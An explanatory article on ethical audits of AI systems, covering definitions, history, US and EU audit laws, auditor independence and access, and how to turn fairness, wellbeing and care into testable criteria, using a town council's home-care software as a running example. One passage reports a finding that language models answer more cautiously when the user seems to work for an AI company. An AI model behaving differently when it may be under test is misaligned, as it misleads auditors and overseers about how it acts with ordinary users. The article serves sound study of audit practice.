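# Ethical Auditing of AI Systems: What Audits Can Verify About Fairness, Wellbeing and Care

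## What an ethical audit of an AI system is

An ethical audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a systematic check of the system, and of the organisation behind it, against ethical values such as fairness. Its criteria differ from those of a technical test, which might check whether a program runs without crashing and responds promptly. An ethical audit might check whether the same program gives worse answers to people who write English as a second language. Companies, regulators, researchers and campaigners carry out such audits, under several names and to very different standards.

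A town council might use software to allocate weekly hours of home care to elderly and disabled residents. It might also give each client a chat assistant that asks every morning how they are and passes worrying replies to staff. Councillors would want to know whether this is fair, whether it does clients any good, and whether anybody is still looking after them. Fairness, as most people use the word, means treating like cases alike and giving nobody less because of who they are. Wellbeing is how well a person's life is going for that person. Care means noticing what someone needs and doing something about it. Most of the difficulty of an ethical audit starts when the auditor has to turn these everyday ideas into statements that evidence can support or undermine.

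### The parts of an audit

Any audit is a systematic assessment of a system or organisation against stated criteria, and its purpose is to hold someone accountable for the result. It needs an object to examine, criteria specific enough for evidence to show whether the object meets them, the evidence itself, and an auditor with some independence from the people who run the object. It also needs a body that can act on the result, such as a regulator, a court or a council committee. Specialists call this body an accountability forum and the organisation under audit the auditee.

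Published definitions agree on most of this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable models. It describes an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. The purpose is to give assurance that the organisation's information is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. The paper separates verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses how something performs. The council's auditor would do both, verifying the supplier's claim that a member of staff reviews every refusal and evaluating the quality of those reviews.

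ISO's international standard *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) allows the criteria to come from legal requirements, management standards and an organisation's own policies. It matters more that the criteria exist before the audit starts, a condition that Mökander (2023), in the field review *Auditing of AI*, treats as part of the definition. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, also recommends that evaluators fix the range of acceptable results before they run a test. Otherwise, an organisation can nearly always look at its results and find a threshold that it passes.

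Independence comes in degrees. A unit of the organisation being audited can carry out an internal audit, and an outside body can carry out an external one. ISO also recognises audits that an organisation makes of its own suppliers, as the council would if it examined the software company. Diakopoulos (2026) argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* that the worth of an internal audit depends on the power and independence of the unit that does it. He suggests using "evaluation" or "assurance" instead when a product team examines its own product.

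If the point of an audit is accountability, its definition should include the forum, but many definitions leave it out or mention only "stakeholders" who receive a report. Diakopoulos argues that an audit produces information, which somebody else then has to understand and use. A careful study of the home-care software that reaches only the supplier's sales department has the other four parts of an audit but no forum.

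Several related activities share some of these parts, and Bogen complains that people in the field use the terms interchangeably. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. GLUE, for example, combines a language model's results on several language tasks into a single score. An auditor may use a benchmark score as evidence, but it becomes an audit finding only once someone has decided what score is good enough, for which use, and who must respond if the system falls short.

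An impact assessment is a forecast of how a system might affect people, often made before the system is in use. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires assessments that compare the likely harms of a high-risk system with the rights in the EU's charter. Such assessments can overlap with audits. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes compliance audits, which compare an object with predefined standards, from risk audits, which use open-ended questions to examine how a system works and what might go wrong. A risk audit of a system that nobody uses yet is much like an impact assessment. The auditor's independence is then a better way to tell the two apart, since an organisation can write its own impact assessment.

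A certificate is a third party's written statement that something meets a certain standard. An audit can supply the grounds for one, but an organisation can also audit itself for internal purposes without certifying anything. Certificates also tend to stay in force after their evidence is out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. They want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

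Readers often cannot tell from the word "audit" which of these things a report describes. *Audit Cards* (2025), an analysis of existing reports on AI evaluations, found that most omitted the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the access they had to the model.

### Where the practice comes from

The word "audit" comes from the Latin *auditus*, a hearing, which in Roman times referred to the official examination of spoken accounts. Mökander dates the modern practice to 1844, when the British Parliament passed the Joint Stock Companies Act and required company directors to give investors audited financial statements. By then, professional managers ran large firms on behalf of shareholders, who needed a way to check on them. Safety audits developed alongside financial audits in response to the dangerous workplaces of the Industrial Revolution, and safety auditors were combining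 checklists with interviews long before AI.

AI auditing's other origin is civil-rights testing. In an audit study, researchers send out applicants, real or fictitious, who differ in one respect such as race, and compare how employers or landlords treat them. Mökander traces such studies to the 1950s, while Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, credit government economists at the US housing department in the 1970s. In the best-known example, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers similar fictitious résumés under different names. Résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than those with black-sounding names. The researchers tested employers without their knowledge or consent. Sandvig and colleagues admit that this breaks the usual rules of research ethics, and they defend it only when the question is important enough.

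They proposed applying the method to computer systems. Their opening example was SABRE, the flight-booking system that American Airlines launched in 1960. Employees noticed that travel agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, and the company arranged the display to favour its own flights. Competitors noticed the pattern and compiled data on it, as the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa recounts in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI’s Black Box* (2026). The airline's president, Robert Crandall, testified that this preferential display was the reason for building the system. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board required operators of such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

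Before Sandvig and colleagues wrote, Latanya Sweeney had found that Google was 25% more likely to show advertisements suggesting an arrest record beside black-sounding names. Penn HCI, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, presents this result as an early audit of AI. Sandvig and colleagues named this kind of work and set out a programme for it. They also saw that an audit of an algorithm usually targets one platform, whose owner can be held accountable, whereas the housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general.

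Researchers have since applied the method to chatbots. Metaxa's group built a dataset of abortion law across the United States, asked several chatbots questions that real people might ask, and checked thousands of replies against the law. Average accuracy was around 78%, but it ranged from 99% in Vermont, which has few restrictions, to 44% in North Dakota, which has many. The group did not need to see the companies' code to measure this.

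Financial auditing and civil-rights testing give AI auditing two conflicting models. In a financial audit, as Metaxa points out, the auditee has a duty to hand over its records, whereas auditors of AI mostly work from outside, without the company's consent. The aims also differ. Michael Power, a scholar of accounting, called financial auditing a "ritual of verification" whose main function is to produce comfort, while civil-rights testers set out to expose wrongdoing. Mökander takes a fairly favorable view of comfort, since regular and open procedures can build trust between parties with competing interests, but he also notes that safety audits can decay into box-ticking and give people a false sense of security. If the home-care supplier and a disability charity each announce an audit of the same software, the supplier may well be aiming to reassure people and the charity to expose wrongdoing.

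### Auditing against ethical principles

An ethical audit is an audit whose criteria come from ethical values or principles. The academic literature mostly calls this "ethics-based auditing", which Mökander and Floridi (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, define as a structured process for assessing whether an entity's past or present behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. The entity can be a person, a department or a technical system. Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, use "ethics-based" because "ethical auditing" might suggest that the auditors conduct the audit in an ethical way.

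On this account, the audit addresses ethical questions that legal compliance leaves open. A council can obey every statute and still leave a client with no way to find out why she lost four hours of care a week. Mökander and Floridi see the auditor's task as identifying the values a system already contains, rather than applying a finished code of ethics. If the allocation formula adds hours for clients who live alone but ignores the exhaustion of a spouse who does the lifting, somebody has decided, perhaps without noticing, that this exhaustion should not affect the allocation.

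The weak point of the definition is the phrase "relevant principles". Consistency with principles is only as good as the principles, and the auditee may be the one choosing them. Mökander, Morley and colleagues warn of "ethics shopping", the habit of picking principles to justify what an organisation already does, and they say plainly that ethics-based auditing is not good in itself. They ask that the principles be coherent and justifiable, which helps but leaves open who judges the justification. Mökander and Floridi add that choosing between incompatible ideas of fairness is a political question, and they hope for answers that are at least publicly defensible. That seems right, but it means the council's auditor can report only whether the council keeps to its principles, and the town has to debate whether they are the right ones.

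### The organisation, the model and the application

An auditor also has to decide what to audit. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues propose three things to examine when auditing large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as the council's chat assistant.

A governance audit examines the organisation's procedures and incentives, and who is responsible for what. Only this kind of audit can establish who at the council has the authority to overrule the software or switch it off, and whether that person would suffer for doing so.

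A model audit examines the underlying model after its initial training and before anyone adapts it to a particular product. It can show whether a fault comes from the model itself or from how it was adapted. If the chat assistant gives false information about medicines, for example, auditors can test whether the underlying model does the same. If it does, every other product that relies on the model may have inherited the problem, and new instructions from the council will at best hide it.

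An application audit examines the finished product in use, and it has to continue for as long as the product is in use. It is the only type of audit that can show what happens to the people of this town, such as whether clients with dementia answer the morning message and what staff do when they don't.

Mökander, Schuett and colleagues argue that these audits give real assurance only when combined. Mökander, Morley and colleagues cite one reason, the "fallacy of the broken part", which is the instinct to find the faulty component and fix it. The evidence they cite indicates that most serious failures come from mistakes in what people asked a system to do, so a system can fail even when it works exactly as its designers intended.

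The scheme needs some adjustment for a case like home care. Its governance audits cover the companies that develop language models. The 2023 paper leaves out the many organisations that build on those models, on the ground that auditing so many scattered actors would be difficult. But the council is one of those organisations, and it is the one that refuses people hours of care. An ethical audit that skipped the council's governance would miss the most important decisions. However, Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of a downstream organisation is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model, which a town council can hardly arrange on its own.

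### Numbers and judgements

Two questions about the home-care system show the main division in the evidence: whether approval rates for different groups are within a set ratio of each other, and whether clients feel able to contest a refusal.

An auditor can answer the approval question with a quantitative compliance test, which compares a measurement with a fixed threshold or rule. If the council approves 60% of applications from one ethnic group and 45% from another, the ratio is 0.75, which fails the test if the council has set a minimum of 0.8. Anyone with the same records will get the same figure. To answer the question about contesting a refusal, the auditor needs a qualitative assessment, a reasoned judgement based on interviews, observation, documents or deliberation, mostly involving the people affected. These people include clients' families, who may never use the software.

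The ratio depends on judgment, as the interviews do. People chose 0.8, which groups to compare, and whether to count a client who asked for twenty hours and received five as an approval. A scoring system for kidney transplants in the United States, Life Years from Transplant, shows how much such choices can matter, because its statistics already implied an answer to who deserves the chance to live longer. According to HASTAC's review of the book *Auditing AI* (2026), auditors measured disparities by age, gender, geography and race, and their results forced a debate about that question.

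Qualitative work can be exact. The council might adopt the criterion that a client who disagrees with a decision knows whom to ring and does not expect to lose hours of care for doing so. An auditor could ask the same questions of thirty clients whose requests were refused, have two people classify the answers separately, and report where the two disagreed. If nine of the thirty said they had kept quiet for fear of losing the hours they had, that would be clear evidence that the criterion was not met.

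The council also cannot replace the interviews with a count of appeals. A low count could equally mean that clients accept the decisions or that they are afraid to object, and the council can only find out which by talking to them. Bogen places assessments on a scale from open exploration of possible harms to measurement of one harm with one defined metric. She grants that the narrowest assessments are the most effective at triggering action, because a missed threshold is hard to dispute, but she warns against pursuing them at the expense of broader inquiry.

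Power wrote in 1996 that auditing is "an active process of making things auditable", and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) applies this remark to AI. A council that expects an audit of its approval rates will start to keep excellent records of them, but it has much less reason to record why a client who lost four hours a week never picked up the phone.

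## Who audits AI systems today, and what the law requires

As of December 2026, most organisations that use AI have no legal duty to let anyone audit it. Organisations that commission an audit usually choose and pay the auditor. Existing audit laws apply mainly to very large technology companies, and most of these laws require the auditor to examine a company's internal procedures. A town council that wanted to know whether its home-care software was fair would need an audit that covers much more than these laws require.

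### Auditors and their tools

AI auditors come from several trades. Schellman, an American firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity, now also sells AI assessments, and BABL AI specialises in AI audits. Accountants have also entered the market. Some auditors are academics. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge, said he had audited around 30 AI companies (Krywko, 2026, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

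Other audits begin without a client. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 813* (2026), says that audits of AI have often followed investigative journalism or public outcry. One of its examples is the tool Twitter used in 2020 to crop pictures around the most interesting part. Users noticed that the tool favoured white faces over Black faces and women over men, and Twitter later confirmed the pattern.

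*The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (Schiff et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 34 auditors in seven countries about their motives, their methods and the obstacles they meet in the private sector. The audits they described follow the same stages as a financial audit. They concentrate on bias, privacy and explainability (whether anyone can give reasons for a system's output) and give little attention to other ethical principles. The paper links this narrow focus to regulators' emphasis on technical risk. It also finds that audits tend to lack robust stakeholder involvement, measures of their own success, and reporting outside the company.

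An audit of this kind could establish that the home-care software treats ethnic groups alike and that the council stores the morning messages securely, without the auditor meeting any clients. The supplier would receive the report, and the town might never see it. Thirty-four interviews can't show how common such audits are, and they predate the laws of 2026. But auditors have little reason to criticize their own work, so their account of its weaknesses is fairly credible. The interviewed auditors also complained of thin staffing, missing data and regulations that nobody could interpret with confidence.

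The available tools have the same emphasis. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2025) interviewed 35 audit practitioners and compared their needs with 435 existing tools. Many of the tools help auditors set standards or evaluate a system's performance. Far fewer help with the work before and after an evaluation, such as discovering harms nobody has thought to measure or using a finding to get something changed. An auditor who has free software for comparing approval rates, but nothing comparable for finding out why clients stopped answering the chat assistant, will probably start with the approval rates.

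### The American laws

An ethical audit of the home-care system would need to measure its results, check the council's procedures and gather clients' views. So far, American law deals mostly with procedures.

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require third-party audits of AI models when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, according to law firm DLA Piper's guide *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). From January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signing, limits this duty to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

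The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks. Each developer writes its own framework, describing how it manages "catastrophic risks", which the Act defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, therefore describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. The audits check internal processes against criteria that the developer largely wrote. A developer could pass with a model that gave disabled people consistently worse advice, because that would not count as a catastrophic risk.

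California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026, and neither requires anyone to undergo an audit. AB 1405 creates a public register, and from 1 January 2029 only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". The statute defines this as an audit of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that an organisation needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The companion law, SB 813, uses the same definition.

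The June draft of SB 813, which the Assembly committee analysed, gave audits a wider scope. A covered audit would have verified whether the AI system itself complied with state law, or assessed it against an "advanced safety standard" written by a new state commission. By September the legislature had dropped the commission and changed the subject of the audit from the system to the controls around it. Some news coverage missed this change. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) still described a system for evaluating whether AI models comply with state law.

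If California law required a council to have a person review every refusal of care, a covered audit could establish whether the council had set up these reviews and whether staff carried them out. It would not need to establish whether clients in the poorer half of town still received fewer hours of care than similar clients elsewhere. One advantage of the narrow definition is that a charity testing the software from outside, using the approach of the housing and employment studies, apparently doesn't have to register.

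SB 813 comes closer to requiring measurement. It lets the state designate auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks as "independent verification organizations". According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, and the state has until January 2028 to settle the criteria for choosing among them. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A company might still want such an audit because the law makes it relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm from the system.

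The California scheme gives people affected by AI a small role. The agency in charge must consult "as appropriate", and may choose from a list of bodies that includes consumer, labour and civil-society groups. Its working groups, however, must include engineers from competing AI companies and experts on AI safety.

At the federal level, companies have only promised to be audited. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: internal controls on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and a board committee that oversees the other three. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX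 have since agreed to hire their outside auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The order of the deadlines is also odd. The companies have until the end of January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their controls in place, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* in The Jerusalem Post. Their deadline for hiring auditors is a month earlier. An auditor could help refine the standards in that month, but it would then be checking its own advice.

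Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers who use automated hiring tools must publish impact ratios, which compare selection rates between groups.

### The European laws

Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each obligation it examines, and the platform must publish the report. The first reports appeared in late 2024.

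These audits cover more ethical questions than the Illinois ones. They examine, among other obligations, the platform's yearly assessment of the risks it creates, including risks to fundamental rights and to people's physical and mental wellbeing. The European Commission's detailed rules of 2024 also let auditors test algorithms with measurements and experiments. But the auditor judges whether the platform assessed and reduced its risks diligently, and a platform can do that while many of its users remain miserable. The Act's preamble suggests that platforms hear users' views by involving affected groups in the risk assessment where appropriate, but this is not a duty.

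The EU's AI Act would affect a town council much more directly. Software that decides who is eligible for essential public services counts as high-risk, and Article 27 requires public bodies to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use such a system. The council would have to describe how and how often it will use the software, which groups the software is likely to affect and what specific harm it could do them. It would also have to explain who oversees the system and how people can complain, and then notify a supervisory authority of the results.

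Article 27 is the only provision here that would require the council to consider which groups of its clients might be harmed. Like other impact assessments, the one it requires needs no outside auditor and is done before there are any results to measure. The Act's preamble mentions involving representatives of the groups likely to be affected, but Article 27 does not require the council to consult them. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including this one, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as the council's, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that already have their own safety laws.

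### Who pays, and who may publish

Nearly all these arrangements let the auditee pay the auditor, and the laws include rules meant to limit the resulting conflict of interest. Illinois forbids a developer to make payment depend on the audit's result and bars either side from holding a financial interest in the other. SB 813 has a similar ban on payment by result and allows only reasonable market rates. The Digital Services Act adds a limit of ten consecutive years for one auditor.

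AB 1405 goes into the most detail about conflicts of interest. Auditors may not evaluate controls that they designed or ran. Nobody may work on an audit if they had a significant role in its subject at the company during the previous 12 months. An earlier draft would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with the auditee for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version forbids them to seek or accept one only during the audit, so they can apply to the company as soon as it ends. Licensed accountants may follow their own profession's rules instead.

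Auditors who can't be paid by result may still hope to be hired again. The auditee selects the auditor, usually negotiates the scope, and can pick someone more accommodating next year. In Desai (2026), *Schellman CEO*, Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai, describes how an evaluator might accept a narrow scope, test what the contract covers and issue a favourable report, which customers then take as an endorsement of the whole system. She criticises the White House accord for leaving open who qualifies as an auditor and what independence means. The gap she points to exists, though her firm would gain from stricter requirements.

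The home-care audit would be more independent if the council's scrutiny committee, rather than the department that bought the software, chose and paid the auditor. It would be better still if the contract let the auditor publish the report without the department's approval.

Even when an auditor is independent, the audited company often controls what the public sees. Illinois requires a developer to publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, but the developer may first remove whatever it considers necessary to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. Under AB 1405, the auditor gives the report to the auditee, and the statute does not require anyone to publish it.

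Some companies have offered more. In June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed a law under which outside evaluators would publish their own review of a developer's risk report and comment on whether its redactions were appropriate. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies, with a right to publish their findings. The company could still redact sensitive or proprietary material, but not a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company which reserves such a right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too harsh, since a report on a security weakness can help an attacker. But someone other than the company being audited could decide what to remove, and none of these schemes provides for that.

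### What the auditor can see

The other choice that limits an audit is how much access the auditor gets. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and see the outputs. For the allocation software, the auditor could submit two applications that are identical except that one client lives alone and the other lives with a frail husband. If the second client gets four fewer hours, the auditor has found a real difference in how the software treats them, and could have done so without the supplier's cooperation.

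Black-box tests become harder to interpret as the number of variables grows. The Assembly committee compares a calculator, whose sums anyone can check, with a college admissions algorithm, where outsiders can hardly separate the effects of essays, grades and extracurricular activities. An auditor who tests a system with a few hundred fictional clients may never try the combination of circumstances that causes a real client to lose care.

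In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that leading language models behave differently depending on who they appear to be talking to, which makes them harder to audit. The researchers kept the tasks the same and varied the user's apparent identity. The differences were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length when the user appeared to work for an AI company. An auditor testing the council's chat assistant should therefore write as an 83-year-old with a sore hip would, and even then can't be certain of getting the answers she would get. Chiodo wants auditors to sample the model when it has no sign that anyone is testing it. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that samples of ordinary use don't reveal new problems before they happen.

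An auditor with internal access can see the code, the data and, for a language model, the weights (the numbers adjusted during training). This can explain a problem that a black-box test has only detected. The auditor might find that the allocation formula subtracts four hours for any spouse at home, whatever the spouse's health, or that the supplier fitted the formula to decisions from a year of budget cuts. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors with access to a model's weights can also test it with more effective attacks and retrain it to bring out behaviour that ordinary questions miss.

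Even with complete internal access, the auditor would learn little about how the council uses the software without documents and conversations with staff. Suppose the council's records show that a manager reviewed every refusal last year. In an interview, she might explain that she has ninety seconds for each case and has never overturned one. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," Chiodo told Krywko. He exaggerates when he claims that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, since the records would at least show the auditor which manager to interview.

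The laws differ in how much access they give auditors. The engrossed Illinois bill grants them "all materials reasonably necessary" but doesn't mention interviews, and it lets the developer restrict note-taking and require auditors to read documents on its premises. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give auditors access to data and premises and to answer their questions, orally or in writing. AB 1405 lets the parties decide how much access the auditor gets, but the auditor's report must describe any material gaps in that access, so readers can see what the auditor couldn't check.

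Access to staff can also make an auditor less independent. Chiodo expects evaluators who have a desk at the company and join its Friday drinks to find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". An auditor who visits only to interview staff would avoid much of this, but would see less of how people work outside interviews.

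### Reassurance without verification

The oldest objection to such audits comes from the accounting scholar Michael Power, who called auditing a ritual of verification. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he described how audits had spread through British public institutions, including hospitals, schools and universities. As they spread, auditors looked less at an organisation's work and more at its system for controlling that work. An organisation could then satisfy the auditor with well-documented controls while its service stayed as bad as before, and staff could end up putting their effort into documenting controls instead of providing the service.

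Critics of AI auditing use the term "audit washing", modelled on "greenwashing". Goodman and Trehu (2022), in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, warn that an inadequate audit can hide a system's problems and give its owner an excuse to carry on. Industry lobbyists make a similar point for different reasons. At a hearing covered by Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405, arguing that a register without clear standards for auditors would encourage work of "inconsistent or questionable" quality and "breed distrust".

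The people building the profession accept that many audits are poor but say that standards will improve them. At the same hearing, Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition said that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements", and that registered auditors could give the public the same confidence in AI. BABL AI's founder, Shea Brown, also testified, and his firm backed the bill as a way to set clear criteria for auditors' independence and conduct. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. She points to a new scheme that combines accountants' examinations of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

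In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) complains that the Illinois law requires an audit by a profession that does not exist. Schiff and colleagues take a more favorable view of the people already auditing AI systems, who are writing the methods and interpreting the rules as they work. Financial auditing also had to begin before it had standards.

Better standards would address careless and compromised auditors, and so most audit washing. They would do much less about Power's complaint, which applies equally to competent, honest auditors told to examine controls. The definition of a covered AI audit almost exactly matches the practice he described. Checking controls is still worthwhile because it can show who can overrule the software, which a table of approval rates cannot. But an auditor who finds the controls in perfect order has learned very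 little about whether an elderly client gets enough help to wash and dress.

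## Turning fairness, wellbeing and care into criteria that can be checked

To check whether an elderly client gets enough help to wash and dress, an auditor must first decide what "enough" means and what evidence would show it. Turning a value into a criterion takes four steps: stating the claim, specifying whom it covers and over what period, choosing the evidence, and defining in advance what counts as failure.

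### From a value to a criterion

Suppose the council has 1,200 home-care clients. The software reads each application form, scores the person's need and converts the score into weekly hours of care, which a social worker can change. The chat assistant sends messages each morning, and a duty officer receives any worrying replies. The council says the system is fair, is good for clients' wellbeing and shows that the council cares about them.

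"The software is fair" contains at least two claims. According to *Ethics-based AI auditing*, a literature review by Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki (2024), the European Union's expert group on AI counts both freedom from bias and the ability to contest a decision as fairness. Software can satisfy one and fail the other. Laine and colleagues also found that some authors apply ethical principles to processes and others to outcomes. Fairness could mean that social workers follow the same procedure for everyone, or that people with the same needs get the same hours. The auditor has to pick one claim at a time and get the council to agree to it in writing.

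The table shows one criterion for each of the council's three values.

| | Fairness | Wellbeing | Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Clients with the same need get the same weekly hours in the poorer and richer halves of town | The morning messages do not make clients lonelier | When a client reports trouble or stops replying, a person acts on it |
| People and period | Everyone the software assessed this year | Clients who live alone, over their first six months with the assistant | All clients, over three months |
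| Evidence | Hours awarded, compared with the need that an occupational therapist finds on visits to 200 randomly chosen clients | A loneliness questionnaire at the start and end, also given to clients still waiting for the assistant, and 20 interviews | Message logs matched with staff records, and phone calls to 40 of the clients concerned |
| Failure | Clients in the poorer half get at least two hours less on average | Loneliness rises by at least one point more (out of ten) among users than among those waiting, or five interviewees have fewer visitors because of the assistant | Nobody responds the same day to a reported fall, or more than four of the 40 clients say the response did not help |

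The two-hour threshold for fairness depends partly on how many visits the council can pay for. The hours given to clients with the same need might vary with a standard deviation of about four hours. With 100 visits in each half of town, the auditor could then estimate the gap between the halves only to within about 1.1 hours either way, so a measured gap of one hour would be compatible with no real gap. Halving that margin would take four times as many visits, or 800 in total. The council may reasonably decide that this costs too much, but the audit report should then say that the audit could have missed a gap of an hour.

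The wellbeing criterion needs the clients on the waiting list as a comparison because people may get lonelier in winter with or without a chat assistant. The phone calls in the care criterion follow the political theorist Joan Tronto, who counts the response of the person receiving care as part of care. Without the calls, a callback in which an officer told a client to take a painkiller would count as a success.

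### What it takes to settle a claim

An auditor can verify some claims from records alone. To check the claim "The council sent a letter giving the reason to every client whose hours fell this year", the auditor only has to compare the list of cuts with the list of letters. "The council told every client why their hours fell" is a borderline case. If a letter went to a woman who can no longer see to read, the records prove that the council sent an explanation but not that she learned the reason.

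Other claims require a measurement that depends on a value choice. Before the auditor can compare the care hours of clients with the same need, the council has to decide whether a daughter's daily visits reduce her mother's need. Then one auditor can calculate the difference in hours and another can check the calculation.

The claim that the assistant forwards worrying replies is a borderline case. Nurses could label a thousand replies, and the auditor could count how many of the worrying ones the assistant failed to forward. But a client who fell in the night may write "mustn't grumble", which few nurses would label as worrying, so the auditor would learn about her fall only by asking her.

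Some claims depend on such accounts from the start. Message logs can't establish, for example, that clients don't feel watched by the assistant. These claims are hard to check for a client with advanced dementia, who may be unable to say whether the messages distress her. The auditor can watch her when a message arrives and talk to the people who know her best, but should state in the report that this evidence is weaker than her own account would be.

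Finally, no audit can settle whether the council spends the right share of its budget on home care. An auditor can report what the council spends and what clients go without, but voters have to judge whether the share is right. Whether the software has made clients' lives better is a borderline case. Nobody can observe the life a particular client would have had without it. But the auditor could estimate the effect on clients as a group if the council introduced the software in half the town first. If the council switched everyone over on the same day, a fair comparison will be much harder to find.

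### Construct validity and the health-cost algorithm

Nobody can observe need, loneliness or fairness directly. Social scientists call such things constructs and measure them through proxies, which are observable things that stand in for them. Income, for example, is a common proxy for social status, though it works badly for a wealthy artist who earns little. Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the concept it is named after. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought this idea from the social sciences into computer science in *Measurement and Fairness*. They argue that many harms from unfair software come from a mismatch between a concept and its measurement.

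They distinguish reliability, which means getting the same result when the thing measured hasn't changed, from validity, which means measuring the right thing. A measurement can be reliable without being valid. Britain's Universal Credit system measured a claimant's income over a one-month window. If someone's monthly wages arrived on 30 March and 29 April, the system could count both as one month's income and cut the benefit. The developers might have caught this reliability problem by moving the start of the window and checking whether the measured income stayed the same.

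The classic case is a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the program's scores, bills, diagnoses and test results for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the extra help if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes and higher blood pressure than white patients with the same score. In a simulation that removed the gap in health, the share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

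The program did not use race as an input. Its developer had built it to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. That is true on average, but care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. A program that predicted costs accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

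An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this. One such test, calibration, checks whether people with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever group they belong to. If R is the score, Y the outcome and E an average, the condition is:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

The program roughly passed when Y was cost, since at the median score care for Black patients cost $5,147 and care for white patients $4,995, but it failed when Y was illness. The result depended on the choice of Y, and the industry had chosen cost. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used programs, including this one, it also judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

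Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of construct validity, and the case shows why an auditor should check several of them. Checks of two aspects would probably have found no problem. The scores had face validity, meaning they looked plausible, since expensive patients usually are ill. They might also have seemed to show convergent validity, or agreement with other measures of the same thing, because rival programs predicted cost as well. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with poorly validated measures gives a false sense of security.

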